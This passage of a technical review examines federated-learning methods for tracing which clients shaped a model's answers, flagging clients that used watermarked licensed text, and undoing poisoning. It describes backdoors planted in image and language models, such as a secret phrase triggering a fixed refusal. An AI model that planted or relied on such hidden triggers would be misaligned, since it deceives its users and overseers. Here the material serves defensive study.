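The sum runs over the neurons j, and cⱼ is the gradient. The factor βⱼ gives more weight to later layers, which usually detect features closer to the final answer.

The next table adds two invented neurons to the earlier example and leaves out the factor β.

| Neuron | Gradient | A's part | B's part | A's part × gradient | B's part × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
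| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 2.40 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Total | | 1.7 | 4.6 | 2.63 | 0.70 |

A ranks first when gradients are used. Without them, B would rank first because it contributes heavily to the second neuron, which hardly affects the answer.

Finally, TraceFL uses the softmax function to convert the totals into shares that add up to one, dividing each client's e^(Tₖ) by the sum of these values over all clients. A gets 87% and B gets 13%. Gill and colleagues suggest reading such a share as the system's confidence that it has found the source. But the shares only compare the clients in that round with one another, so they would add up to one even if the real source had already left the group.

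### How often TraceFL finds a client with the right data

Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL on four image datasets, including one of 107,180 colon tissue images and one of 58,830 abdominal CT images, and on two text datasets. They used ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 for the images, and BERT and the original GPT, which has 117 million parameters, for the text. Both text models classified text rather than generating it. The simulations had 100 to 1,000 clients, ten of which usually trained in each round.

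The team divided the data among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard random method whose parameter α controls how alike the clients' data are. A small α gives most clients examples from only a few classes. Most tests used an α of 0.3.

For correct answers, a trace counted as successful if the top-ranked client had training data with the predicted label. TraceFL passed this test 99.12% of the time on average. However, the test can be easy to pass by chance. If six of the ten clients in a round have at least one picture of a cat, a random pick succeeds 60% of the time when the answer is "cat". The paper gives no baseline for random picks. The results with α = 0.1 are the most convincing, because fewer clients have each label and a random pick succeeds less often. TraceFL's accuracy hardly changed there, although DenseNet's own accuracy peaked at about 35% in one such test.

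Even a perfect score would show only that the client had relevant data, because naming a hospital with one picture of mucus counts as correct whether or not that picture influenced the answer.

The responsible client was clearer in tests with wrong answers. In groups of ten clients, the researchers changed one label throughout one client's data, for instance from cancer-associated tissue to fat, and used TraceFL to trace the resulting mistakes. TraceFL found the faulty client every time in all 12 image settings and 94% to 100% of the time in the six text settings, compared with 10% for a random pick.

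TraceFL's accuracy stayed above 99% as the group grew from 200 to 1,000 clients. However, TraceFL compares only the clients in the current round, so varying the number per round is a more relevant test. With 20 to 50 clients training in each round, accuracy was 100%. It also stayed high when clients added random noise to protect their data. A trace took 3.7 seconds on average.

### FedDebug and the odd model out

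The comparison in those tests was an earlier system by the same team. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *FedDebug*, looked for a client whose whole model behaves unusually, without starting from a particular answer. The server needs no real data for this, because it tests the models on random images:

1. It generates random images and keeps up to ten on which different groups of at least five clients agree about the label.
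2. For each image, it records which neurons are active in each client's model.
3. It leaves out one client at a time and counts how many active neurons the others have in common.
4. It accuses the client whose absence leaves the most neurons in common.

Suppose that among four hospitals, A, B and C share 900 active neurons, while every group of three that includes D shares fewer than 700. FedDebug would therefore flag D. It always flags a hospital, even if all four are honest, because one group of three will always share the most active neurons.

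When all of one client's labels were wrong, FedDebug identified that client on every test image in groups of 10, 30 and 50 clients. When only 40% of the labels were wrong, its accuracy in identifying the client fell to about 58% with DenseNet and 88% with ResNet. With two to seven faulty clients, its average accuracy was 90.3%. Most of the errors came from ResNet-50 in groups of 50, where accuracy was between 50% and 80%.

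In the TraceFL tests, only one label was wrong and the honest clients also had different mixtures of classes. FedDebug's average accuracy on images fell to 32%:

| Dataset | α = 0.3 | α = 0.7 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | 0% | 21.5% | 44.4% |
| Colon tissue | 0% | 54.7% | 68.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11.3% | 22% |
| MNIST | 14% | 86% | 36% |

The two zeros are worse than chance. An honest hospital that specialised in a few diseases evidently looked more anomalous than the one with the wrong label. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because FedDebug is designed to find a faulty model rather than the source of an answer.

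The version of *FedDebug* for the Flower training framework comes with a note that the original tests covered only one round of training and no data divided among clients using a Dirichlet distribution. It also includes a demonstration that the method is sensitive to its settings. With a much higher threshold for counting a neuron as active, the program blamed an honest client on seven of ten test images.

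### Tracing generated text

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it, so ProToken scores the clients separately for each token and then adds up the scores.

Tracing every neuron would take too long. *ProToken* estimates that tracing a 100-token answer from a billion-parameter model with five clients would require 500 billion calculations. ProToken therefore uses only the last few transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up most language models. Early blocks mostly handle grammar and basic meaning, while later ones hold more of what the model has learned for a specific task.

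In each block, ProToken selects two layers. One combines the results of the attention mechanism, which collects relevant information from earlier tokens. The other is the last layer of the feed-forward network, which processes this information further. Both are linear and have no activation function of their own, so the division among clients is exact at that point.

For each token, ProToken proceeds as follows:

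1. It runs the global model and records the input to each selected layer.
2. It calculates the gradient g, which measures how strongly each number in the layer's output affects the score of the chosen token.
3. It gives the same input to the corresponding layer from each client's model and records the output hᵢ.
4. It multiplies hᵢ by g entry by entry and adds up the products over all selected layers.

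The client's score for a whole answer is then

Pᵢ = Σ (over tokens) Σ (over layers) hᵢ · g

Suppose a medical model refuses a harmless question about migraine with "I'm sorry, but…". The clients' scores for "I'm" may be almost equal, since all their models learned this word before federated training began. A hospital whose data contained many such refusals may score higher than the others for "sorry". Small differences like this add up over the sentence.

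ProToken also uses softmax to turn the scores into shares, which exaggerates small differences in long answers. If one hospital scores 0.3 higher than another on each of 20 tokens, it ends up 6 points ahead, and its share is about 400 times as large (e⁶). A share close to 100% can therefore reflect a small but consistent lead.

Unlike TraceFL, ProToken doesn't multiply a client's score by its share of the data. The part of the score that comes from the previous global model is therefore the same for every client, and only the changes from the latest round affect the ranking. The score resembles FLForensics' influence score, but covers a single round.

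### Test results for ProToken

It is hard to know which client's training data led a language model to give an ordinary answer, especially if the model could already have given it before federated training. The researchers solved this by planting a backdoor in which two of six clients trained on prompts that contained a secret phrase, followed by a fixed refusal. When the finished model gave that refusal, it could only have learned it from those two clients.

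The tests combined four language models with medical, financial, mathematical and programming data. The models came from the Gemma, SmolLM2, Llama and Qwen families and had between 270 million and one billion parameters. Every client had 2,048 examples and took part in all ten rounds. A trace counted as correct if the top-ranked client was one of the two with the backdoor.

ProToken was correct 98.62% of the time on average. Results ranged from 40% to 100% and improved quickly after the first one or two rounds, once the model had learned the backdoor properly. The tests used only five answers per setting, so one mistake could lower a result by 20 percentage points.

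When the researchers traced answers with one layer at a time, average accuracy was 66.34% with gradients and 35.71% without them. The lower figure is barely better than a random pick, which would have been right a third of the time, though *ProToken* describes it as a meaningful signal. Nearly all of the useful information therefore seems to come from the gradients. Combining several layers also helps a lot, since the last three were enough for 100% accuracy in a separate test on finished models.

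In a larger test, 25 of 55 clients had the backdoor and ten clients trained in each round. ProToken was correct 92% of the time with Gemma and 95.24% with Qwen. A random pick would be correct about 45% of the time, so this test was in one respect easier than the smaller one. In every error, ProToken picked an honest client, which happened in 8% of the Gemma traces.

Tracing took 1.10 seconds with three monitored layers of the Gemma model and 1.42 seconds with nearly all of them. The slowest of the four models took up to 1.87 seconds. These times are for a short refusal, and a longer answer would take more time because every token needs its own gradients.

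### From contribution to responsibility

Gill and colleagues define the clients most responsible for an answer as those that trained on data with the predicted label. In everyday language, "responsible" usually implies that the answer would have been different without the client, and often that the client did something wrong, but a high contribution score does not establish either.

Many clients may have data that supports the same answer. Suppose eight of ten hospitals have thousands of scans of healthy lungs, and the model correctly calls a new scan healthy. The top-ranked hospital might get 13% of the credit and the eighth 12%. If the top-ranked hospital had never joined, the answer would almost certainly have been the same. It would be unfair to give that hospital the whole reward, or all the blame if the answer were wrong. For a language model, part of the credit belongs to the text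 it learned from before federated training, but ProToken divides all the credit among the clients.

The tests largely don't cover this situation. In the ProToken experiments, a few clients taught the model something that no other client's data contained, which is a reasonable imitation of a backdoor or a corrupted dataset. These experiments don't show how well ProToken would divide the credit for an ordinary answer about migraine, to which all six clients and the original model might have contributed.

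Earlier rounds are missing from the scores too. In Xue, Niu and colleagues (2020), *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning*, a client's influence is the difference between the actual model and the one that the group would have trained without that client. Measuring this directly would mean repeating the whole training for every client. Xue and colleagues estimate it round by round instead:

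effect after round t ≈ M · (effect after round t−1) + effect of leaving the client out of round t's average

M describes how the other clients' training carries an earlier difference forward. Suppose a client's absence would have changed a parameter by 0.4 in the first round, and 90% of a difference survives each round. If the client never trains again, its effect after the second round is still 0.36, but a method based only on the second round gives it a score of zero. Xue and colleagues point out that if five clients out of 100 train in each round, such a method gives a score of zero to the 95 clients that don't train in that round.

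However, in complex networks the error of the estimate can grow exponentially over many rounds, so Xue and colleagues drop the inherited part for any layer where it starts to grow. Their estimates of each client's effect on the model's overall error had a correlation of 0.99 with the results of retraining for a simple model, but only 0.62 for an image-recognition network. They did not test the method on individual answers.

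Removing a single client is also an imperfect test of responsibility, because of the problem with duplicate poisoned examples that Rose and colleagues described. An investigator could use contribution scores to pick a group of suspects, then retrain the model without all of them to see whether the wrong answer disappears.

A wrong answer also doesn't imply that any client made a mistake. Suppose the model mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour. TraceFL might name a cancer centre with thousands of correctly labelled tumours, because its data contributed most to what the model learned about tumours. The published tests with wrong answers always included one client with false labels. Neither TraceFL nor ProToken has a rule for when to name no client, so a group that treated the top-ranked client as the culprit would make a false accusation after every ordinary mistake.

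Contribution scores used for payment have similar weaknesses. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, found that some scores changed substantially when the server changed its rule for combining updates, even though the clients' data stayed the same. A dishonest client could also raise its own score, as in the study by Gao, Hui and colleagues, or lower a chosen competitor's. Either attack required the other clients' updates and at least some of the server's test data. Pejo and colleagues did not test TraceFL or ProToken, but their results are a reason not to treat a score as a fixed fact about a client.

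A ranking is therefore most useful as a lead. If the same hospital ranks first for many similar mistakes, and other hospitals have plenty of data with the same label, it makes sense to ask that hospital to check its records. The score alone is not evidence of a fault, but the check might find some, such as a batch of mislabelled scans.

### What the server must see

None of these systems needs the clients' training data, but all of them need individual client models.

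| System | Client models | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| FedDebug | All participants' models from one round | Random test images |
| TraceFL | All participants' models from one round | The global model, the input and each client's share of the data |
| ProToken | The selected layers of all participants' models from one round | The global model and the prompt |
| Xue and colleagues' estimate | All participants' models in every round | Samples of gradients from the clients' training |

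The server can trace an answer months later only if it has kept the client models that were combined into the version that produced the answer. Ten client copies of the original GPT take up about 4.7 gigabytes per round at four bytes per parameter. Keeping only the final round's models saves space, but the ranking then can't include a client that caused the problem in an earlier round and did not train in the final one.

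Ordinary secure aggregation therefore rules out all four methods. Zhang and colleagues designed FedAttr for that case.

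## Attribution when individual updates are hidden: FedAttr

Most tracing methods use clients' individual updates, but secure aggregation hides these from the server, which could otherwise try to reconstruct the clients' data from them. In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) call this conflict between tracing and privacy a fundamental trade-off. They propose a compromise in which the server learns the sum of the updates from each of several smaller groups of clients.

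FedAttr also works with sums over groups. Zhang and colleagues released it in May 2026 to find clients that have broken a licence rather than attacked the model. Suppose a medical publisher licenses its articles to several hospitals for use in their own models only, and some of them use the articles to fine-tune a language model that they share with others. These hospitals follow the training protocol and send genuine updates, so the publisher has to look for traces of its text because there is no backdoor to find.

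### How marked text leaves a trace in a model

The publisher marks the text before distributing it, for example by having a language model rephrase each document. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a green list, with 25% of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. The rephrasing model raises the probability of green tokens as it writes. Another model that later trains on this text picks up a slight preference for green tokens.

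To test a model, the publisher has it write some text and counts the green tokens. If G of n tokens are green, the score is

z = (G − 0.25·n) / √(n × 0.25 × 0.75)

An unmarked model should score around zero. In a text of 512 tokens, it would produce about 128 green tokens, while 160 would give a score of 3.3. Longer samples make weaker preferences for green tokens detectable. Zhang and colleagues used 256 answers of up to 512 tokens each, or at most about 131,000 in all. If the tokens were independent, a green share of 25.5% instead of 25% in a sample of that size would give a score of 4.2.

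The publisher can also hide invented facts in its documents. In the FedAttr experiments, one set of 5,000 documents described a fictitious clothing company called Velvet & Vibes, with made-up details such as its designer and photographer. A model that correctly answers questions about these details was probably trained on the documents.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls such traces radioactivity and reports that they are hard to detect when the training text has no watermark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that a test can detect watermarked training text with a p-value below 0.00001 even if only 5% of the text is watermarked. The p-value is the probability that a model trained without watermarked text would score at least as high on the test.

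In federated learning, a positive test on the global model shows the publisher that at least one client used the documents, but not which one.

### Subtracting one group from another

FedAttr estimates a client's update by comparing groups that include the client with groups that don't. Suppose hospitals A, B, C and D have the updates 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 0.7. The server wants to estimate C's update but can only ask for sums over at least two hospitals. It draws two random companions for C, say A and B, and gets the sum 1.5. It then draws two random hospitals other than C, say A and D, and gets 0.9. The difference is

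1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 = 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.7

A's update cancels out, but B's and D's remain as noise, so the estimate is 0.4 too low. The table shows the estimates for all possible draws.

| Group with C | Minus A and B (0.5) | Minus A and D (0.9) | Minus B and D (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (1.5) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A, C and D (1.9) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B, C and D (2.0) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The nine estimates average exactly 1.0. For every draw that leaves B's update with a plus sign, an equally likely draw swaps C's companions with the other group and leaves B's update with a minus sign, so the noise averages out whatever the updates are.

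In three of the nine draws, the clients grouped with C are the same as those in the other group, so the difference reveals C's update exactly. FedAttr rejects these draws and tries again. The remaining six estimates still average 1.0, because the rule keeps or rejects a draw and its swapped version together.

With more clients, the server draws several groups of each kind and subtracts one average from the other:

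estimate for client i = average sum of M groups with i − average sum of M groups without i

The main experiments used M = 5, with six members in each group that included the client and five in each of the others. The variance of the noise is roughly proportional to 1/M, so doubling the number of groups roughly halves it.

### From estimates to an accusation

The server sends each estimate to the publisher, which holds the secret key. Adding the estimate to the current global model gives a rough version of that client's model, which the publisher can test for the watermark.

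To remove what the global model had already learned from the watermark, FedAttr subtracts the global model's own score:

score of client i in round t = test(global model + estimate) − test(global model)

Suppose the global model scores 6.0. Adding an innocent hospital's estimate gives 6.3, and adding a guilty hospital's gives 9.5. A threshold of 4 on the raw scores would flag both hospitals. The differences from the global model's score are 0.3 for the innocent hospital and 3.5 for the guilty one.

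One round gives only a weak signal, so the publisher combines the scores from T rounds with Stouffer's formula:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_T) / √T

If the scores stay the same each round, the guilty hospital's Z is 3.5 after one round, 4.9 after two and 7.8 after five, while the innocent hospital's is 0.7 after five. A consistent signal grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, but independent noise grows only with √T, so dividing by √T keeps the noise constant while the signal continues to rise.

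### Test results

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, for five rounds with ten clients. Each client had about 20,800 conversations and trained only small added modules with 24 million parameters. Marked text made up 20% of the training text for three of the clients.

The team tested both kinds of watermark with two rules for combining the modules. FedIT averages them. FLoRA places the clients' tables of numbers side by side and merges them into the model, which avoids the error from averaging each table separately. The next table shows the range of results across these four settings, each run three times.

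| Method | Needs individual updates | Guilty clients found | Innocent clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAttr | No | 100% | 0% |
| Testing each update directly | Yes | 56–100% | 57–71% |
| FLForensics, original clustering | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| FLForensics, different clustering | Yes | 33–100% | 19–24% |
| FLDetector | Yes | 0% | 14–24% |

The comparison with FLForensics and FLDetector has limited value because both are designed to detect attacks, and nobody attacked the model here. The comparison with direct testing is more informative because it shows that subtracting the global model's score mattered more than having accurate updates.

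FedAttr added 32 minutes (6.3%) to 8.5 hours of training. Testing for the watermark took 27 minutes, and calculating 500 group sums took five.

FedAttr also found every guilty client in groups of up to 100, though with a smaller model. When only 5% of a guilty client's text was marked, the average final score was 4.74, not far above the threshold of 4. FedAttr was less reliable when clients' data differed greatly, because the leftover updates no longer cancelled as well. In one such test, it found 67% of the guilty clients after five rounds and all of them after ten. With even more uneven data, it again found 67% after five rounds, but also flagged 11% of the innocent ones.

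### How safe are innocent clients?

The main experiments included 84 tests of innocent clients. Even with no errors in 84 independent tests, the actual rate of false accusations could be about 3.5%, far above the 0.01% needed for a group of 100 clients.

Innocent clients' final scores don't always follow a standard bell curve, under which only about 0.003% of them would exceed the threshold of 4. When the server drew three groups of each kind instead of five, the innocent clients' average score was 3.90, just below the threshold. With two groups of each kind, FedAttr flagged 29% of them. The very small p-values that Zhang and colleagues report are based on a standard bell curve, so they are not reliable error rates.

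They also prove a limit that allows for some bias:

chance of flagging an innocent client ≤ e^(−(γ − ε√T)² / (2ν²))

Here γ is the threshold, ε is the largest average score per round that an innocent client can have, and ν describes the spread. The experiments measured ε at about 1.2 and ν at about 0.85. With five rounds and a threshold of 4, the limit is about 30%. If innocent scores averaged exactly zero, it would be about 0.002%. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on a small bias that the publisher would have to measure beforehand.

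A lasting bias also accumulates like a real signal. At 1.2 per round, an innocent client would be expected to cross the threshold in the twelfth round. This did not happen in a 20-round test, where the innocent average reached only 1.32, but more rounds don't necessarily make an accusation safer.

The experiments were also easier than some real cases because each guilty client had its own secret key or its own fictitious company. A publisher that gives every licensee a different mark can test the global model for each mark and see whose copy someone used. FedAttr is most useful when several clients have text with the same mark, which the published tests don't cover. In that situation, leftover noise from one guilty client's update could raise an innocent client's score.

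### What the privacy limit leaves out

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much one estimate reveals about one client's update in one round. Its main term is

(d/2) · ln(1 + 1/(aN))

where d is the number of independent directions in which the updates vary, N is the number of other clients in each group, and a depends on how the server draws the groups. In the main experiments aN was 0.44, which gives about 0.85 bits per direction. With 100 clients and N = 33 it would be about 0.15 bits. A second term covers noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. The proof also assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution, which is rarely true of hospitals.

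The more serious problem is that the server sees the group sums. In the four-hospital example, FedAttr would never subtract the sum for A and D from the sum for A, C and D, because the result is C's exact update. But the server can get each sum from a different permitted draw and calculate 1.9 − 0.9 itself to get C's update, 1.0.

In the main experiments, the server received 100 sums in every round, each over a random group drawn from only ten hidden updates. With that many sums, it can almost always solve for every update exactly. Zhang and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can from what it sees, and such a server could recover the updates this way without breaking the protocol.

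Xhemrishi and colleagues measure the problem by finding the fewest clients that any combination of the group sums, added or subtracted, can involve. If that number is r, the clients have only as much privacy as secure aggregation among r clients would give them. Suppose five clients form two groups, one with clients 1, 2 and 4 and the other with clients 2, 3 and 5. No combination of the two sums involves fewer than three clients, so r is 3. For FedAttr's 100 sums, r would almost always be 1, which means no protection from the server.

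The publisher sees less because it gets only the estimates, one for each of the ten clients. But if it learned which groups the server had drawn, these would usually give it enough equations to recover the updates too.

More information accumulates over rounds. If a client's update changes little from round to round, averaging the server's estimates of it across rounds removes the noise, just as averaging within a round does. Even ordinary secure aggregation has this weakness. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) explains that a server can reconstruct individual models from several rounds of totals if it knows which clients took part in each round and the models have almost stopped changing.

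FedGT avoids some of these problems by assigning clients to a few overlapping groups in advance. The server tests each group's combined model for signs of poisoning. If the group with clients 1, 2 and 4 fails and the one with clients 2, 3 and 5 passes, clients 1 and 4 become the suspects. Using fewer groups preserves more privacy but makes it harder to tell which clients are responsible, and if every group fails, FedGT flags everyone. The method is designed to detect poisoned data and has not been tested for finding marked text.

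### Whether secure aggregation would answer these queries

FedAttr assumes that the server can use secure aggregation to get the sum of updates from any group of clients above a minimum size, any number of times. Ordinary protocols don't allow this. With pairwise masking, for example, the masks cancel only in the sum over the clients that agreed on them. The server can leave out clients that have dropped out, but it can't choose a new group for the same masked updates.

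*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), a more recent protocol, is equally strict. Each run produces one sum, and the clients that help with decryption stop if too few updates arrive. With the paper's 5% limits on dropouts and on malicious clients, they would require updates from at least 90% of the clients. The server would have to start a separate run for every FedAttr group.

Each client would belong to about 55 of the 100 groups in a round. If it had to send a newly masked update for each, at two bytes per parameter, it would upload about 2.7 gigabytes per round instead of 48 megabytes. The reported five minutes cover only the server's calculation of the sums. With FLoRA, the server also can't place the clients' tables side by side if secure aggregation hides them, so the clients would have to send the products of their tables, which are much larger.

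FedAttr can handle clients that miss whole rounds. With 20 clients, half of them taking part in each of ten rounds, it still found all the guilty ones and flagged no others. It is less clear what happens if a client drops out partway through a round, when the server has only some of its sums. The noise might no longer cancel, and two sums that differ only by the missing client would reveal that client's update.

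FedAttr assumes that clients are honest. A client that expects the test could rephrase the documents before training, which might weaken the preference for green tokens. It could also send a different update to each group, if every group required a new upload. A client working with the server could reveal its own update, removing part of the noise that protects the other clients.

### Proving that a hidden update follows the rules

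Cryptography offers another way to hold clients accountable. Instead of estimating a hidden update, the server can require each client to prove something about it. Armadillo combines secure aggregation with such proofs:

1. Each client encrypts its update with a new random key. The server can add the encrypted updates together, but it needs the sum of the keys to decrypt the total.
2. The client splits its key among a committee of other clients, using Shamir secret sharing as in threshold watermarking. The key has only 256 numbers, so this is much cheaper than splitting the update.
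3. The client attaches zero-knowledge proofs that it encrypted the update correctly, split the right key and kept the update within agreed size limits. The server rejects any client whose proof fails.
4. Committee members check their shares. A member that receives a bad one sends the server a complaint with proof, and the server removes the client that caused it.
5. The members add up their shares for the remaining clients. The server uses these totals to decrypt the sum of the updates.

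The proof in the fourth step also protects honest clients, because a malicious committee member can't invent a bad share.

The size check uses the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose an update has the entries 3 and 4, whose squares add up to 25, and the limit is 6² = 36. The remaining 11 equals 3² + 1² + 1² + 0², so the client can prove that

36 = 3² + 4² + 3² + 1² + 1² + 0²

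without revealing any of the numbers being squared. If the entries were 5 and 4, their squares would add up to 41, and no squares of whole numbers could make up the difference of −5. An additional proof keeps the numbers small enough that a client can't cheat by using arithmetic that wraps around.

The proofs take a client about one second for an update with 1,000 entries and 15 seconds for one with 16,000. The client sends between 166 and 660 kilobytes. Each sum takes three rounds of communication, compared with 9 to 13 for the closest earlier system, which matters when the server has to wait for slow phones.

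Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and explicitly excluded large language models. The modules in the FedAttr experiments had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest update tested with Armadillo. If proof time kept growing in proportion to the number of parameters, a client would need about six hours per round for the proofs on one processor core.

An honest client is very unlikely to fail these checks by chance, so a failed proof is much stronger evidence than a high FedAttr score, but it points to a problem with the update's encryption or size rather than with the training data. A hospital that trains on unlicensed articles or mislabelled scans can still pass every check by sending a correctly encrypted update of normal size. Armadillo also assumes that the server follows the protocol.

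VeilFL keeps clients anonymous until their updates have failed several size checks. Two servers run each check, and each receives a random-looking part of the update, such as 5.1 and −4.8 for an update of 0.3. If the check fails, both servers sign a record of the rejection. An outsider can verify the signatures but can't repeat the check, so the evidence is only as trustworthy as the two servers. The accountability layer adds 1,248 bytes to each submission. A committee carries out the steps to identify a client, each of which takes less than 4.3 milliseconds. Mishra and colleagues did not include the size check in their timings.

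Some systems deliberately avoid identifying the clients they reject. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server discards updates that point in an unusual direction and proves that it applied this rule correctly. The proof doesn't reveal which clients the server rejected or how many, partly because attackers could use this information to design updates that just pass. This spares honest clients with unusual data from public suspicion, but the other members can't use the proof to find out who keeps sending bad updates.

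## Removing a malicious client's contribution: FedRecover

Expelling a malicious client prevents it from doing further harm, but the global model keeps what it has already learned from that client. If the hospitals in the tumour example expel the member that planted the backdoor, the model will still label a tumour "healthy" when a scan contains the white square.

### Going back, starting again or training on

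The quickest repair is to return to a version of the model from before the attack, but the server doesn't know in which round the attack began, as Cao, Jia and colleagues point out in *FedRecover* (2022). If the malicious clients took part from the first round, the only clean version is the untrained model.

Retraining from scratch without the clients identified as malicious is the most reliable option, and researchers judge other methods against it. However, every honest client has to repeat all its training, and some of the phones that took part the first time may no longer be available.

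The group can also continue training with only the honest clients. A network gradually forgets what no client reinforces, but *FedUP* notes that this takes many rounds once the model has stopped improving.

FedRecover is a form of retraining that requires less work from the clients. The server goes back to the untrained model and repeats the training round by round without the malicious clients. In most rounds, it estimates the honest clients' updates instead of requesting them.

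### Correcting the stored updates

The server still has the honest clients' updates from the original training, but it can't just replay them. The clients calculated each round's updates for that round's poisoned model, whose parameters differ from the clean model's. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) replayed the updates unchanged for a model that classifies handwritten digits. The model misclassified 85% to 90% of the digits, which is close to random guessing.

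FedRecover treats an update as a gradient, so a positive update lowers the parameter and a negative one raises it. Suppose hospital A's data fit best when a parameter is 2, and A's gradient is half the difference between the parameter's current value and 2. In round 50 of the original training, attackers had pushed the parameter to 4, so A sent 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1.0. In round 50 of the repeated training, the parameter is 1. A's gradient would now be −0.5, which would raise the parameter toward 2, but replaying the stored 1.0 would lower it further.

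The server can't see A's data, but it can work out how A's gradient depends on the parameter. Suppose A sent exact updates for the same earlier round in both trainings: 0.4 when the parameter was 2.8, and −0.6 when it was 0.8. The gradient changed by 1.0 over a distance of 2.0, a slope of 0.5. The estimate for round 50 is then

1.0 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = −0.5

which is correct. For a whole model, the formula is

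estimated update = ḡ + H·(ŵ − w̄)

where ḡ is the client's stored update, w̄ the original global model in that round and ŵ the recovered one. H is the Hessian, a table of slopes with a row and a column for every parameter. For a million parameters it would have a trillion entries, so the server never writes it out. An algorithm called L-BFGS approximates the product H·(ŵ − w̄) directly from a few earlier rounds with exact updates. Cao and colleagues used two.

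The slope in the example is the same everywhere, but in a neural network it varies, and the estimation errors can build up. FedRecover therefore asks the honest clients for exact updates on four occasions:

- Warm-up covers the first 20 rounds and gives the server its first slopes.
- Periodic correction takes place every tenth round and keeps the slopes up to date.
- Abnormality fixing applies when an estimate contains an unusually large number. The server then asks that client for its real update.
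- Final tuning covers the last five rounds, so that training doesn't end on an estimate.

In a run of 2,000 rounds, the clients are scheduled to work in 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 rounds, so they avoid about 89% of the work.

Cao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between the recovered model and a retrained one. For small learning rates, the distance settles at no more than about 2M/μ, where M is the largest estimation error and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. The proof assumes that the server has identified every malicious client and that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't meet the second condition, so the evidence that FedRecover works for them comes from experiments.

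### What the server must have stored

FedRecover needs every global model and every client's update from every round. Storing them took up to 200 gigabytes in the experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million phones, each taking part in 100 rounds, would require about 100 terabytes, even with a small image-recognition network.

As with FLForensics, storing updates rules out ordinary secure aggregation and creates a privacy risk. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes Starfish, a system that reduces this risk by dividing the update history between two servers, which repair the model together without either seeing the updates. This protects privacy only if the servers do not collude.

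### Accuracy, backdoors and cost

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on two image datasets, a dataset of shopping records and a dataset of smartphone movement data. In each case, 20% of the clients were malicious. The table shows the results for handwritten digits with 100 clients, after an availability attack and after a backdoor attack.

| Rule for combining updates | Wrong answers, availability attack | Wrong answers, backdoor attack | Backdoor success | Client work saved |
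|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 5% | 6% | 0% | 88–89% |
| Median | 8% | 10% | 1% | 87–89% |
| Trim | 7% | 9% | 1% | 88–89% |

Retraining gave similar error rates. In a harder test with 40 malicious clients and the Trim rule, the backdoor worked every time before the repair. FedRecover and retraining each reduced its success rate to 1%, and both resulting models had a 7% error rate.

FedRecover's accuracy depends on both the estimates and the corrections. When the server used only the scheduled exact updates and skipped the rounds in between, the error rate was 52% to 68%. After the availability attack on the digit model, the error rate with the Trim rule rose from 7% to 37% without periodic correction and to 26% without abnormality fixing. Final tuning mattered more on the shopping records, where omitting it raised the error rate from 13% to 18%.

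The 88% saving is relative to retraining in which clients process one small batch of data per round, far less than is usual in federated learning. When Cao and colleagues had clients process 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much computation. A group with fast computers and slow connections might therefore prefer to retrain.

### Faster repairs since FedRecover

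Removing a participant's influence from a federated model is now called federated unlearning, and later methods need less history than FedRecover. Crab, which Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, stores about 60% of the rounds and 70% of the clients' updates in each. It also revives the idea of going back to an earlier version of the model. The server picks the latest version that the malicious clients had barely influenced, rather than looking for a perfectly clean one.

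Restarting from an earlier version of the model, as Crab does, saves little time if there are many attackers. In a training run of 40 rounds, Crab could go back to rounds 5 to 7 when few clients were malicious, but only to rounds 2 or 3 when half were. If it allowed more malicious influence and started from a later version, the repaired model became much less accurate.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on handwritten digits after a backdoor attack by 6 of 20 clients, including the paper's own method, FAUN, and an older one, FedEraser. FedEraser collects new updates from honest clients and rescales them to the size of the stored ones.

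| Method | Backdoor success | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 s |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |

FedRecover was slower than retraining and less accurate. Jiang and colleagues had also found it slower per round. The original claim that FedRecover saves the clients work can still hold, because it moves much of that work to the server, but a consortium may get its model back sooner by retraining. FedRecover may be less accurate because clients went through their data five times per round, while its formula treats an update as a single gradient.

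FAUN keeps only the last ten updates from each malicious client. The server uses a small clean dataset to amplify the harmful effect of these updates, then subtracts the result from the model. It does this for ten rounds while the honest clients train, and they then train normally for another 40 rounds.

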